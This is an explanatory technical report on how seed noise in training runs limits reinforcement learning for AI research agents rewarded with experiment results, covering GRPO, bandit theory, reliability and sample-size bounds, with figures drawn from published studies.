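# How seed noise limits reinforcement learning from research-outcome rewards

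## Rewarding a research agent with the result of its experiment

Reinforcement learning from research outcomes trains AI research agents on the results of the experiments they propose. A research agent is a program that uses a large language model to propose an experiment, write the code for it and run it. Many such agents rely on prompting alone, so the model doesn't change as the agent runs more experiments. Reinforcement learning instead uses each experiment's result as a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded proposals more likely. However, two runs of the same training recipe with different random seeds (the numbers that fix every random decision in a run) will produce different scores. Sometimes the scores differ by more than the gap between a good proposal and a mediocre one, in which case the reward reflects luck more than the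 merit of the proposal.

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model this way on two problems, pre-training a small language model and improving an algorithm that teaches a model mathematics. A few months earlier, in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) did the same with data-science competitions from Kaggle. In both cases, the system executes what the agent has written and turns the score into the reward, a pattern that *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) describes as common in this line of work.

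### One training step

Si and colleagues' pre-training problem starts from nanoGPT, a compact public codebase, and a recipe that trains a 124-million-parameter model on web text for 25 minutes. The score is the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text outside its training data. The unmodified recipe reaches a loss of 3.255.

A step begins with a prompt that contains this code and asks for an improvement. The model reasons and then writes an idea in plain language. Suppose it proposes keeping a running average of the small model's weights during training and evaluating the averaged weights instead of the final ones. This proposal is the research choice, or the "action" in reinforcement learning terms. A second language model, whose weights never change, receives the idea without the reasoning and turns it into code edits. It drafts ten versions in parallel, has two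 chances to repair a draft that does not fit the codebase, and passes on the first that fits. A scheduler then runs the modified recipe on eight free GPUs, the chips that do the training. The run produces a validation loss, for example 3.240. Si and colleagues use the reciprocal of the loss as the reward, so that higher is better, which gives 0.3086 against 0.3072 for the unmodified recipe. An idea whose code crashes gets a reward of 0.

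The algorithm updates the model only after comparing the rewards of 128 ideas, all generated from the same prompt. The 128 experiments run side by side on 1,024 GPUs and take 25 minutes each, so one update uses more than 400 GPU-hours. The algorithm therefore cannot waste samples as it could in training on arithmetic problems, where checking an answer takes almost no compute.

Yang and colleagues had a three-billion-parameter model write an entire contest solution, from the choice of method to the code, and used the grader's score on held-out data as the reward. Because a small model's programs often fail, they also gave partial credit. A program that fails outright gets −10, and each milestone it passes, such as loading the data, adds 0.1.

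### The reward as a true effect plus chance

Whatever the metric, one equation describes the reward from a run that finishes:

R = μ(a) + ε

The research choice is *a*, and μ(a) is its true effect, meaning the average change in score, relative to the unmodified recipe, over infinitely many reruns with fresh seeds. Nobody can observe μ(a) directly. The term ε is the chance part of a single run's result. It has mean zero, and its standard deviation σ is the seed noise. Rewarding the raw score instead of the change adds the same constant to every reward, which doesn't affect comparisons between choices. The automated agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which works on aerospace control problems, measures this noise before it accepts any improvement, because the noise is "the run-to-run variability a real gain must exceed".

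ε has several sources. Training usually starts from random weights, and a different start leads to a different finished model. The order of the training examples is also random. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) isolates these two sources. It reran a fine-tuning recipe with the same corpus, settings, number of steps and benchmark, changing only the seed, which set the initial values of a small set of added weights and the order of the data. The paper calls the resulting spread of scores "the distribution of results produced by doing nothing at all".

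Even with a fixed seed, the hardware can add some variation. A GPU sums many numbers in parallel, and the order in which it adds them can change between runs. Each addition rounds its result, so a different order can give a slightly different total. Over thousands of training steps, these tiny differences can grow into visible ones.

The measurement itself is a further source. If the finished model generates its answers by random sampling, the same weights can score differently on two evaluations. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in small grid worlds, separates this evaluation noise from real differences between training runs. In its simplest form the separation is a sum of variances:

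σ² = σ²(training) + σ²(evaluation) / m

where m is the number of evaluations that go into the score. More evaluation shrinks the second term and leaves the first untouched. Only another training run gives a fresh draw of the first, and the training run is the expensive part.

A research agent's reward also depends on chance in how its idea is coded. Two attempts to code the same idea may differ, and one may contain a bug. Si and colleagues mention promising ideas that their coding model could not execute, and they regard these as noise in the reward. Since σ is the spread when the *same* code runs again, it omits this variation and somewhat understates how much of the reward is chance.

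Crashes also need separate treatment. In the nanoGPT problem, a crash loses the full 0.307 of reward. In a preliminary test, the best of 50 ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 lowered the loss from 3.255 to 3.237, which raised the reward by only 0.0017. Whether the code runs therefore changes the reward about 180 times as much as that improvement does. Seed noise does little to hinder learning to avoid crashes, but it makes it harder to learn which of the ideas that run are better.

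### From the reward to the weights

The model's weights, written θ, define a policy πθ(a): the probability that the agent proposes each research choice *a*. A policy-gradient method changes the weights after an experiment by the rule

θ ← θ + α (R − b) ∇θ log πθ(a)

The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make choice *a* more likely, and α is the step size. The baseline *b* is a reference level of reward, and R − b is the advantage. A choice becomes more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below, in proportion to the difference.

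Without a baseline, rewards of 0.3086 and 0.3050 would both push up the ideas that earned them simply because those ideas ran, even though the second made the recipe worse. Subtracting a baseline *b* removes the part of the reward that the two ideas share. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) states that this does not distort what the model learns as long as *b* does not depend on the choice it helps to score. The probabilities of all choices sum to one, so ∇θ log πθ(a) averages to zero over the policy's own choices, and multiplying it by a constant leaves that average at zero. The average update is therefore the same for every such *b*, but individual updates vary less around it when *b* is near the policy's expected reward.

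That expected reward has to come from somewhere. Older methods often train a second network to predict it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, does without the second network and, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains, estimates the baseline from the scores of a group. The policy produces G proposals from one prompt, they earn rewards R₁ to R_G, and proposal *i* receives the advantage

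Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

Suppose four proposals change a benchmark score by +1.9, −0.7, +0.3 and −1.1 points. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation 1.16, so the advantages are +1.55, −0.69, +0.17 and −1.04. Training reinforces the first proposal most strongly, whether its 1.9 points came from a good idea or a lucky seed.

Each reward here is included in its own baseline, which mildly violates the condition on *b*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by Nathan Lambert, shows that without the division by the standard deviation, the GRPO advantage differs by a constant factor, G/(G−1), from a version that averages only the *other* proposals' rewards. For a group of 128, the difference is less than 1%. The full algorithm also caps how far one batch of results can raise or lower the probability of a proposal, and it penalizes drift away from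 the original model.

### Why the problem is close to a bandit

Reinforcement learning often deals with long chains of decisions, in which an early decision matters because of what it makes possible later. In these systems, the agent makes one decision and, after a delay, receives one number as its reward. Yang and colleagues focus on the case where the agent tries to solve the task in one answer. Si and colleagues use one fixed prompt per research problem, so the agent faces the same situation every time it attempts a given problem.

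This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines whose average payouts differ and are unknown to the player. The player can learn about a machine only by pulling its lever, and each payout is partly luck. Here, each research choice a is a lever, μ(a) is its average payout, and ε is the luck of the pull.

The bandit problem is not an exact match for this setting. Its player keeps a tally for each of a limited number of levers, whereas a language model can propose a practically unlimited number of experiments and keeps no tally. Each result instead updates weights that all the model's proposals share, so a high reward for an experiment on weight averaging will also make similar ideas more likely, whether or not they are good. The match is even weaker for an agent that reads one result before designing the next experiment. Yang and colleagues tried a modest version of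 this, in which half of the prompts asked the model to improve an earlier solution. But in the single-step case, the bandit problem captures the main difficulty, which is that the agent must learn which choices have high average rewards from individual rewards that are mostly luck.

### Two choices half a point apart

Suppose the score is benchmark accuracy in percentage points, and the seed noise σ is 1.5 points. This is an ordinary value. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents tried to improve small language models, most standard deviations over three training seeds were between one and three points. Suppose also that the true effects of the agent's proposals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of τ = 0.5 points, which we call the effect spread. The median gap between two randomly chosen proposals is then 0.48 points, so we consider a typical pair, A and B, where A is truly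 better by Δ = 0.5 points.

Now run each of them once. The observed difference is

R(A) − R(B) = Δ + ε(A) − ε(B)

Both runs contribute noise. If the runs are independent, the variances add to 2σ² = 4.5, which makes the standard deviation of the difference 2.12 points, more than four times the gap. With normally distributed noise, the probability that B comes out ahead is

P(R(B) > R(A)) = Φ(−Δ / (σ√2)) = Φ(−0.24) ≈ 0.41

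where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A single run of each choice ranks the two wrongly about 41% of the time, and tossing a coin would do so 50% of the time. The formula contains only the ratio Δ/σ, here one third, so the same figure holds for validation loss or any other scale on which the gap is a third of the noise. If the gap were as large as the noise, the error would fall to 24%.

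When A and B make up the whole group, GRPO does not reduce the effect of such a mistake, because dividing by the standard deviation of two rewards turns the advantages into +1 and −1, whether the scores differ by five points or by a twentieth of a point. About 41 of every 100 such updates make the worse choice more likely instead of the better one.

The better choice wins more often than it loses, so the results carry some signal. How many experiments does it take to show reliably that A is better than B? How much does the noise slow an algorithm that updates on every result instead of waiting for a clear lead? Under what conditions will a few lucky runs of B make the policy stop trying A?

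## How large seed noise is beside the effects of research choices

The answers to all three questions depend on how large true effects are relative to seed noise. For two research choices, the effect-to-noise ratio is Δ/σ. For the whole set of choices an agent proposes, it is τ/σ, where the effect spread τ replaces the gap Δ. Both ratios are one third in the running example.

Reliability expresses the same comparison as a share of variance. If the agent runs each of many research choices once and every choice is equally noisy, the variance of the scores is τ² + σ², and reliability is the fraction that comes from true effects:

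ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 2.25) = 0.25 / 2.5 = 0.10

Chance therefore produces 90% of the variation in the agent's rewards. If the agent reran every proposal with new seeds, the correlation between the first and second scores would also be 0.10.

When effects and noise are both normally distributed, a proposal's expected true lead over the average proposal is ρ times its observed lead. A proposal that scores 2 points above average is therefore probably better by only about 0.2 points. The run barely reduces the uncertainty about the true effect, lowering its standard deviation from 0.50 to 0.47.

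Reliability is r²/(1 + r²), where r = τ/σ is the ratio of effect spread to seed noise. When effects are small relative to the noise, reliability is roughly proportional to r², so halving the effect spread to 0.25 points cuts reliability from 0.10 to 0.027. Reliability is 0.5 when the effect spread equals the noise and 0.8 when it is twice the noise.

### Which standard deviation counts

Measuring σ requires full reruns with new seeds, so researchers may be tempted to use a standard deviation they already have instead. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, distinguishes the standard deviation between seeds from several others that researchers may confuse with it.

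A finite test set is one source of uncertainty. A model that could answer half of all possible questions will rarely score exactly 50% on a particular benchmark. With n questions and an accuracy of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that. Near 50% accuracy, the margin is ±16.3 points for 36 questions, ±4.4 points for 500 and ±3.1 points for 1,000. One of Verma's models scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on a later set of 500.

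Papers usually report this margin, partly because a single training run is enough to calculate it. It measures how much the score would change with different questions, whereas σ measures how much it would change with different seeds. If an agent scores every experiment on the same questions, the error from the choice of questions is the same each time, so reruns cannot reveal it.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) used GRPO to train an eight-billion-parameter model to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. To test whether the model's decisions depended on the content of its written reasoning, they either cut the reasoning off halfway or replaced it with neutral filler of the same length. Their measure was the share of decisions that changed with the filler minus the share that changed with the cut.

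With a reward for correct decisions only, three training seeds gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant across test examples, with p-values of 0.020, 0.0015 and less than 0.001, so a researcher with only one run could have reported either a positive or a negative effect. The standard deviation across the three runs was 0.09. Adding a bonus for dependence on the reasoning changed the three-run average by less, about 0.06. Mendi and Bent concluded that a comparison of rewards should count training runs, not test examples.

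Variation between checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during a training run, is no substitute for measuring variation between seeds. Checkpoints from the same run share their starting weights and their order of training data. If an unlucky seed makes the whole run go badly, its last ten checkpoints may have similar scores even though another seed would have done much better.

σ includes evaluation noise as well as training noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured evaluation noise without any retraining. They tested each combination of three models, two sets of agent software and two sampling settings ten times on 500 software-repair tasks. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the best and worst of the ten evaluations differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which should make a model's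 output deterministic, did not remove the variation. On a benchmark like this, evaluation alone could produce the 1.5 points of noise in the running example.

### Measured seed noise

Machine-learning researchers knew about seed noise well before agents began to propose experiments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues took ten runs that differed only in their seeds and averaged them in two groups of five. The two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier and colleagues found that data sampling, initial weights and the choice of training settings all markedly affected benchmark results.

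*ParetoRSI-Gym* measures seed noise in a setting close to the one in this report. Its agents select fine-tuning data over five rounds to improve a small model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code. For one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the paper gives standard deviations over three training seeds on tests that the agents never saw. The median of the 15 distinct values is 1.7 points, and the smallest is 0.7. The two largest are 5.6 on mathematics, where the agent Claude Code selected the data, and 6.9 on code, where the agent Codex selected it.

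Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the noise is normal, the 95% interval for σ extends from about half the observed value to more than six times it. Some of the scatter among the 15 figures must therefore be estimation error, but that does not explain the two largest well. If σ were 2 points everywhere, only about one set of three runs in 2,500 would show a standard deviation of 5.6 or more. Either some settings are much noisier than others or an occasional run fails badly.

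*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* suggests that seed noise can come from occasional failed runs. Three runs of the same recipe for teaching a model to reason in Greek, each with a different seed, scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points (95% interval 2.3 to 27.7). In the low-scoring run, the model did not answer in the requested form on 41% of the questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, and its score on logic problems fell by about 20 points. The paper estimates that this training variation is roughly twice the ±3.4-point error from the choice of test questions.

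A bell curve describes this noise poorly. If one run in three loses eight points, a good research choice can get a very low reward by chance, but no run gains eight points by chance. Three runs are too few to establish how often such losses occur, and the researchers measured them in only one recipe for one model.

Verma uses a σ of about 5 points for reinforcement learning on language models. The running example's 1.5 points is close to the median in *ParetoRSI-Gym* and well below the other two figures, so the example has fairly low seed noise.

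### How large the true effects are

*ParetoRSI-Gym* reports both seed noise and improvement for Qwen3-4B-Base on the same tests, so the two can be compared directly. The table shows the average change from the original model over three seeds, at the round that did best on the benchmarks visible to the agent. The ratio is the size of the change divided by the standard deviation across seeds.

| Domain | Claude Code: change | Seed SD | Ratio | Codex: change | Seed SD | Ratio |
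|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −4.4 | 1.7 | 2.6 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Science | +1.4 | 2.7 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Medicine | +4.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 | +2.8 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| Finance | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | +0.4 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Code | +6.9 | 2.0 | 3.5 | −1.2 | 6.9 | 0.2 |

Six of the ten ratios are about 0.5 or less. With three seeds, these changes can't be distinguished from no change, because a true effect of zero would give a ratio above 0.47 half the time. The other four changes are larger than the noise. But each ratio can reflect several rounds of data selection, with tens of thousands of training examples, and therefore many research choices. A single choice within a round will often have a smaller effect.

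*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* isolates one such choice, which examples to train on. The researchers scored every training example for how well it showed reasoning in progress, including false starts and corrections. They trained on the best 15,607 and, for comparison, on 15,607 drawn at random from the same pool. Before the experiment, they predicted that selection would raise the score by more than 2 points. It raised the score by 0.5, the same gap as in the running example. If this recipe is as noisy as the one they reran, the effect-to-noise ratio is about 0.11, a third of the ratio in the running example.

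Some effects are large enough to detect in a single run. A crash is the extreme case, as the nanoGPT rewards showed, but a serious mistake in a recipe can also stand out. In one *ParetoRSI-Gym* run, Claude Code chose mathematics examples with short answers because more of them fitted into its token budget. The model normally gained accuracy by reasoning at length, and its mathematics score fell by 20.1 points, about three times the largest standard deviation in the paper. In the next round, the agent switched to long reasoning examples, and the score rose above its starting level.

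Early improvements to a weak model can be just as visible. The largest gain in *ParetoRSI-Gym* was 14.8 points on medical questions, for a three-billion-parameter model that started at 23.7%. Part of the gain came from learning the answer format, because the model had often failed to end its answer with an option letter. The large reward for fixing such a defect is available only once.

The effect spread also depends on who makes the proposals. *ParetoRSI-Gym* tested a setup in which an agent collected the data and a person chose which examples to use, with the same token budget and training procedure. For the three-billion-parameter model, the person's selection raised the mathematics score from 38.9% to 65.7%, while Claude Code's own selection lowered it to 34.6%. A small τ can therefore mean that the agent keeps proposing similar choices even though much better ones exist. Consistent with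 this, the datasets from two runs of the same agent overlapped more than three times as much as those from runs of different agents.

### Why the ratio tends to fall as research succeeds

When a research choice works, researchers add it to the baseline, so it can't provide the same gain again. If they tend to find the largest improvements early, smaller ones remain. Improvements also overlap. Two changes that fix the same weakness add less together than the sum of their separate gains. Later gains can therefore shrink without any reduction in seed noise.

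Training the agent also shrinks the effect spread by making its proposals more alike. Suppose the agent in the running example learns never to propose anything from the worse half of its original choices. Its average proposal improves, but the standard deviation of the upper half of a bell curve is 0.60 times that of the whole curve, so τ falls from 0.50 to 0.30 points. With σ still at 1.5, reliability drops from 0.10 to 0.04, which makes further improvements harder to learn.

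The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 in the shortest time, shows how improvements can shrink. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the starting point in early 2024 was 45 minutes on eight GPUs. By January 2025 the record was about 3 minutes. The list of records in *modded nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, had reached number 21 by then, so the average record cut the time by roughly an eighth. The time then stayed near 3 minutes until July, but contestants had not run out of improvements, and three months of new ideas brought it down to 2 minutes and 20 seconds. Those three months saved 40 seconds in total, compared with 42 minutes in the first phase.

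By 2026, many plausible ideas no longer helped. djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, reports failures with several newer optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates. These optimizers depend on averages that build up slowly and need more than 1,500 steps to become useful. Some changes to the training schedule and a form of weight averaging, the first section's example of a research choice, also failed. djdumpling suspects that the task is "too short and too optimized" for these optimizers, which might still help in a longer version of the contest. So the same research choice can have a positive true effect on one baseline and none on another.

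As the effects of research choices shrink, the effect-to-noise ratio holds steady if the noise shrinks equally fast, and rises if the noise shrinks faster. When the score is accuracy, noise falls automatically as a model approaches 100%, but it can fall more slowly than the effects. Suppose the only noise is independent chance on each of 500 questions, with its maximum standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/500) at accuracy p, and each successful research choice removes a tenth of the remaining errors. At 50% accuracy, the choice gains 5 points against noise of 2.2 points, a ratio of 2.2. At 95% accuracy, it gains 0.5 points against noise of 1.0 point, a ratio of 0.5.

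Larger evaluation sets can reduce the noise further, depending on where it comes from. Retrained models may differ at random on individual questions, and those differences average out as the number of questions grows. But if one seed produces a model that is worse across the board, more questions will only measure its weakness more precisely. In the running example, quadrupling the test set has these results:

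- If all of the noise arises question by question, σ falls from 1.5 to 0.75 points and reliability rises from 0.10 to 0.31.
- If half of the noise variance arises that way, σ falls to 1.19 points and reliability rises to 0.15.
- If whole runs move up or down together, σ and reliability stay where they were.

The failed Greek run belongs mostly to the last case. A model that omits the requested answer line on 41% of 1,000 questions would probably omit it at a similar rate on 10,000.

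Changing the score can help more than enlarging the test set. Validation loss registers small improvements in the model's predictions that would not change any answer from wrong to right. It still varies between runs, so the speedrun rules in *modded nanogpt* require enough runs to show, at p < 0.01, that the average loss is no higher than 3.28. Prime Intellect, a company that has let AI agents work on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time, describes a similar requirement. It is meant to prevent "seed hacking", which means claiming a record because of a lucky seed.

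OpenAI's parameter-golf contest, another competition to train small language models, gives an idea of how precisely loss can be measured. Its rules for record submissions require an improvement of at least 0.005 in loss over the leader, also at p < 0.01. If we treat the leader's loss as exact, an entry that wins by 0.005 over ten runs will pass a standard t-test only if σ is below about 0.0056, slightly more than the required improvement. The best of 50 ideas in Si and colleagues' preliminary test lowered the loss by 0.018. If the noise in their recipe were also around 0.005, that idea would have an effect-to-noise ratio above 3, ten times that of the running example. This is only a rough indication of the differences loss can detect, because the two recipes differ and the best of 50 ideas doesn't show how large a typical idea's effect is.

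The training method can also affect seed noise. Verma compared two versions of a training setup and found that the one storing the model's weights in a compressed 4-bit format had about a third of the seed noise of the other. In the running example, the same reduction would lower σ to 0.5 points and, if τ stayed at 0.5 points, raise reliability from 0.10 to 0.50.

How much seed noise matters can depend heavily on the choice of score, as the three Greek runs show. Their accuracy varied by 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or recipe that the researchers had measured in a single run. Their median reasoning length was 132, 148 and 152 words, down from 1,010 before fine-tuning, a change of about 80 times the standard deviation across seeds. An agent rewarded for shorter reasoning could learn from almost every run, but it would learn to shorten the reasoning, whatever happened to accuracy.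 A less noisy score speeds up useful learning only if it ranks research choices in much the same order as the result that researchers want.

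## How many experiments it takes to tell a better choice from a worse one

Information theory sets a minimum number of experiments that any learning method needs to tell two research choices apart. The minimum depends on the effect-to-noise ratio and on how often the method may be wrong. In the running example, it is about 15 runs of each choice if the method may be wrong 5% of the time. The best practical rule for a fixed number of runs needs about 49 of each, and a conventional significance test needs about 142.

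### The lower bound for two choices

Suppose the true effects of choices A and B differ by Δ, but the agent does not know which choice is better. Either A's true effect is higher by Δ, or the two effects are swapped. A method runs each choice n times and picks a winner based on the 2n scores. In both cases, the probability that it picks the wrong choice should be at most δ.

The derivation starts from how different the scores look in the two worlds. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more probable the scores are in the true world than in the other one. For a single score with normal noise, shifting the mean by Δ gives a divergence of Δ²/(2σ²). Swapping the true effects shifts the mean of every score by Δ, and the divergences of independent runs add up, so

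KL = 2n · Δ²/(2σ²) = nΔ²/σ²

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which dates from 1978, turns this divergence into a limit on errors. For any rule that names a winner,

P(names B when A is better) + P(names A when B is better) ≥ ½ e^(−KL)

A rule that is nearly always right must nearly always pick A in the world where A is better and B in the world where B is better. But its choice depends only on the scores, so if the two worlds produce similar scores, the rule will make similar choices in both, and many of those choices will be wrong in at least one of them.

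If each error has probability at most δ, the left side is at most 2δ. Therefore 2δ ≥ ½ e^(−nΔ²/σ²), and taking logarithms gives

n ≥ (σ²/Δ²) · ln(1/(4δ))

In the running example σ/Δ is 3, so at δ = 0.05 the bound is 9 × ln 5 = 14.5, or 15 runs of each choice. Halving the gap Δ quadruples the bound, while cutting the error probability δ from 5% to 1% only doubles it, to 29.

The bound applies to any method that learns about A and B only from their scores, whether it trains a neural network or keeps a tally. Dividing the runs unevenly between A and B does not reduce the number needed, because a run of either gives equal information about which world is the true one. Prior knowledge can help, since a language model trained on the research literature may favor A before the first experiment and will be right without any runs if the literature is right. But it will also favor A in the world where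 B is better, so it does not meet the requirement of a low error in both worlds.

The formula also assumes that the noise is normally distributed. If occasional failed runs cause much of the standard deviation, as they seemed to in the Greek reasoning recipe, detecting and discarding them could reduce the number of experiments needed. This works only if the research choice does not make failures more likely.

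Discarding information about the scores raises the bound. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applies the same inequality to evaluations that record only yes-or-no judgments, such as which of two outputs a person prefers. GRPO in groups of two also keeps only the winner of each pair. In the running example, A wins 59% of the time, and a record of wins and losses contains 63% of the information in the scores, so the bound rises from 15 runs of each choice to 23.

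### What an actual comparison needs

The simplest rule is to run each choice n times and pick the one with the higher average. The difference between the averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n), so the probability of picking the worse choice is

Φ(−Δ√n / (σ√2))

After 15 runs of each choice, the rule picks the worse one 18% of the time. Reducing this to 5% takes 49 runs of each, since n = 2 × 1.645² × σ²/Δ² = 48.7.

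When the noise is equal and normal and the number of runs is fixed in advance, no other rule does better in both worlds. The true requirement is therefore 49, and the bound of 15 is correct but loose. It is loose partly because of the factor ½ in the inequality. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) proves a version with a factor of about 0.69, which raises the bound to 18.

Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough can also save runs. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) describes the classical way to do this, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. The test runs the choices in pairs, keeps a running total of how strongly the scores favor one choice over the other, and stops when the total passes a threshold. As the permitted error approaches zero, it needs a quarter as many runs on average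 as a comparison of fixed size. At a permitted error of 5%, the saving is smaller, and the test needs about 24 runs of each choice instead of 49.

Wald's test requires knowing the size of the gap, but not which choice is ahead. A research agent usually knows neither. To keep its error rate at 5% whatever the gap, it must also rule out the possibility that B is ahead very slightly. This is harder to rule out than a full swap of the two effects, because each true effect needs to move only to their midpoint, a distance of Δ/2 instead of Δ. KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so each run provides a quarter of the information.

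For this case, Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier prove a lower bound of 76 runs of each choice on average in the running example. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016) raise it to 95 with a sharper version in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*. Both bounds are consistent with the figure of 49, because a comparison with 49 runs of each choice is wrong 5% of the time if the gap is 0.5 points, but more often if the gap is smaller.

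Splitting the runs equally between two recipes is best when both are equally noisy. Otherwise, each recipe should get runs in proportion to its standard deviation. Kaufmann and colleagues show that an equal split never needs more than twice the optimal number of runs. With standard deviations of 1.5 and 4.5 points, it needs 25% more than the optimal number.

### Significance tests and seed tables

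Researchers who want to publish an improvement usually ask for a statistically significant result. The standard calculation fixes two probabilities. If the choices are equally good, the test should report a difference only 5% of the time. If they differ by Δ, it should detect the difference 80% of the time, which is its power. The number of runs per choice is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/Δ² ≈ 15.7 σ²/Δ²

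where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points of the normal distribution that correspond to the two probabilities. In the running example this gives 142.

The significance test needs almost three times as many runs as the comparison of averages because it must distinguish a lead of Δ from no lead, a gap of only Δ. Picking the higher average requires distinguishing a lead of Δ for A from a lead of Δ for B, a gap of 2Δ. After 49 runs of each choice, the better choice has the higher average 95% of the time, but the difference is statistically significant only 38% of the time. After 142 runs of each, picking the higher average is wrong only about once in 400 comparisons.

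An agent that has to try something next can act on weaker evidence than a paper needs. If A and B are equally good, it does no harm to pick either one, so the agent has no reason to guard against wrongly concluding that one is better. Even so, comparing one pair at 49 runs each takes 98 experiments, about three quarters of a full training batch in Si and colleagues' system.

Two published tables confirm the formula. Bjarnason and colleagues list the runs per agent that an evaluation needs at 80% power. At their median noise of 1.5 points, the same as in the running example, detecting an improvement of 2 points takes 9 runs and detecting 1 point takes 36. Detecting half a point takes the 142 runs given above. Rerunning a finished agent takes far less compute than a new training run, but the arithmetic is the same.

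The table is less reliable where the run counts are small. For an improvement of 5 points with noise of 1.5 points, it gives two runs per agent, which is correct if the researcher already knows σ. If the researcher must estimate σ from those four runs, a t-test will detect the improvement only about 45% of the time instead of 80%.

Verma does the calculation for reinforcement learning with seed noise of about 5 points. Detecting a 5-point improvement takes 16 seeds per setup, a 3-point improvement takes 44, and a 2-point improvement takes 99. At that noise level, the half-point gap in the running example would take 1,570. One caption in the book calls a 5-point gain defensible with three seeds, but the table above it and the formula both give 16. Three seeds would detect such a gain only 23% of the time.

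### More than two choices

A research agent chooses among many proposals, and finding the best of K choices is known as best-arm identification. The two-world argument extends to this problem one choice at a time. Suppose choice *i* is worse than the best by Δᵢ. In an alternative world, its true effect is higher by slightly more than Δᵢ, which makes it the best, and everything else stays the same. Only runs of choice *i* can distinguish these worlds, so the method must run it on the order of (σ²/Δᵢ²) · ln(1/δ) times. Adding up over all choices gives a total of order

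Σ (σ²/Δᵢ²) · ln(1/δ)

where the best choice counts with its lead over the runner-up.

In *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004) proved a bound of this form for rewards of 0 or 1. Kaufmann and colleagues extended it to more general rewards and to finding several of the best choices at once. For normally distributed noise, Garivier and Kaufmann showed that the exact constant lies between Σ 2σ²/Δᵢ² and twice that sum, and gave an equation for computing it.

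Most of the experiments go toward telling the best proposals apart. Suppose an agent considers ten proposals whose true effects lie at the typical positions of ten draws from the running example's bell curve. The best is 0.27 points ahead of the second and 1.54 points ahead of the last. Solving the equation shows that identifying the best with a 5% chance of error takes at least about 850 experiments on average. The optimal method uses 77% of them on the top two proposals and 14% on the bottom seven.

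The experimenter does not know at the start which two proposals need those runs. Garivier and Kaufmann's algorithm, Track-and-Stop, estimates the true effects as it goes and adjusts its runs toward the proportions that would be optimal if the estimates were right. They warn that this alone can fail, because a few unlucky scores can make the algorithm stop testing a good proposal and so never correct the mistake. Track-and-Stop therefore gives every proposal a minimum number of runs.

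The problem is much easier if any choice within ε of the best will do. A near-tie then adds at most about 1/ε² to Mannor and Tsitsiklis's sum, instead of 1/Δᵢ². With a tolerance of half a point, a proposal 0.05 points behind the best adds a hundredth as much as it would if the method had to find the best one.

### Losing little reward is a different goal

A method may instead aim to collect as much reward as possible while it learns. The measure is regret, the total reward lost by not always making the best choice. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved the classic lower bound in 1985. For any method that learns well whatever the true effects are, regret over T experiments must eventually grow at least as fast as

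Σ (Δᵢ / KLᵢ) · ln T = Σ (2σ²/Δᵢ) · ln T

where the sum covers every choice except the best, KLᵢ is the divergence between one score of choice *i* and one score of the best choice, and the right side assumes normal noise. To keep the chance of a lasting mistake low, the method has to go on testing choice *i* occasionally, about (2σ²/Δᵢ²) · ln T times in all. Each test loses Δᵢ on average.

When A and B differ by half a point, the bound gives 18 · ln T runs of B over T experiments. For 1,000 experiments, that is 124 runs of B and a loss of 62 points, compared with 250 points for choosing at random. The bound applies only when T is large. At T = 100, it gives a loss of 41 points, more than the 25 points lost by choosing at random.

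When two choices are closer together, telling them apart takes more runs but picking the worse one loses less, so identifying the better choice and keeping regret low require different behavior. If the gap is 0.05 points instead of 0.5, finding the better choice by comparing averages takes about 4,900 runs of each. But an agent that picks the worse one for 1,000 experiments loses only 50 points in total, compared with 500 at the larger gap.

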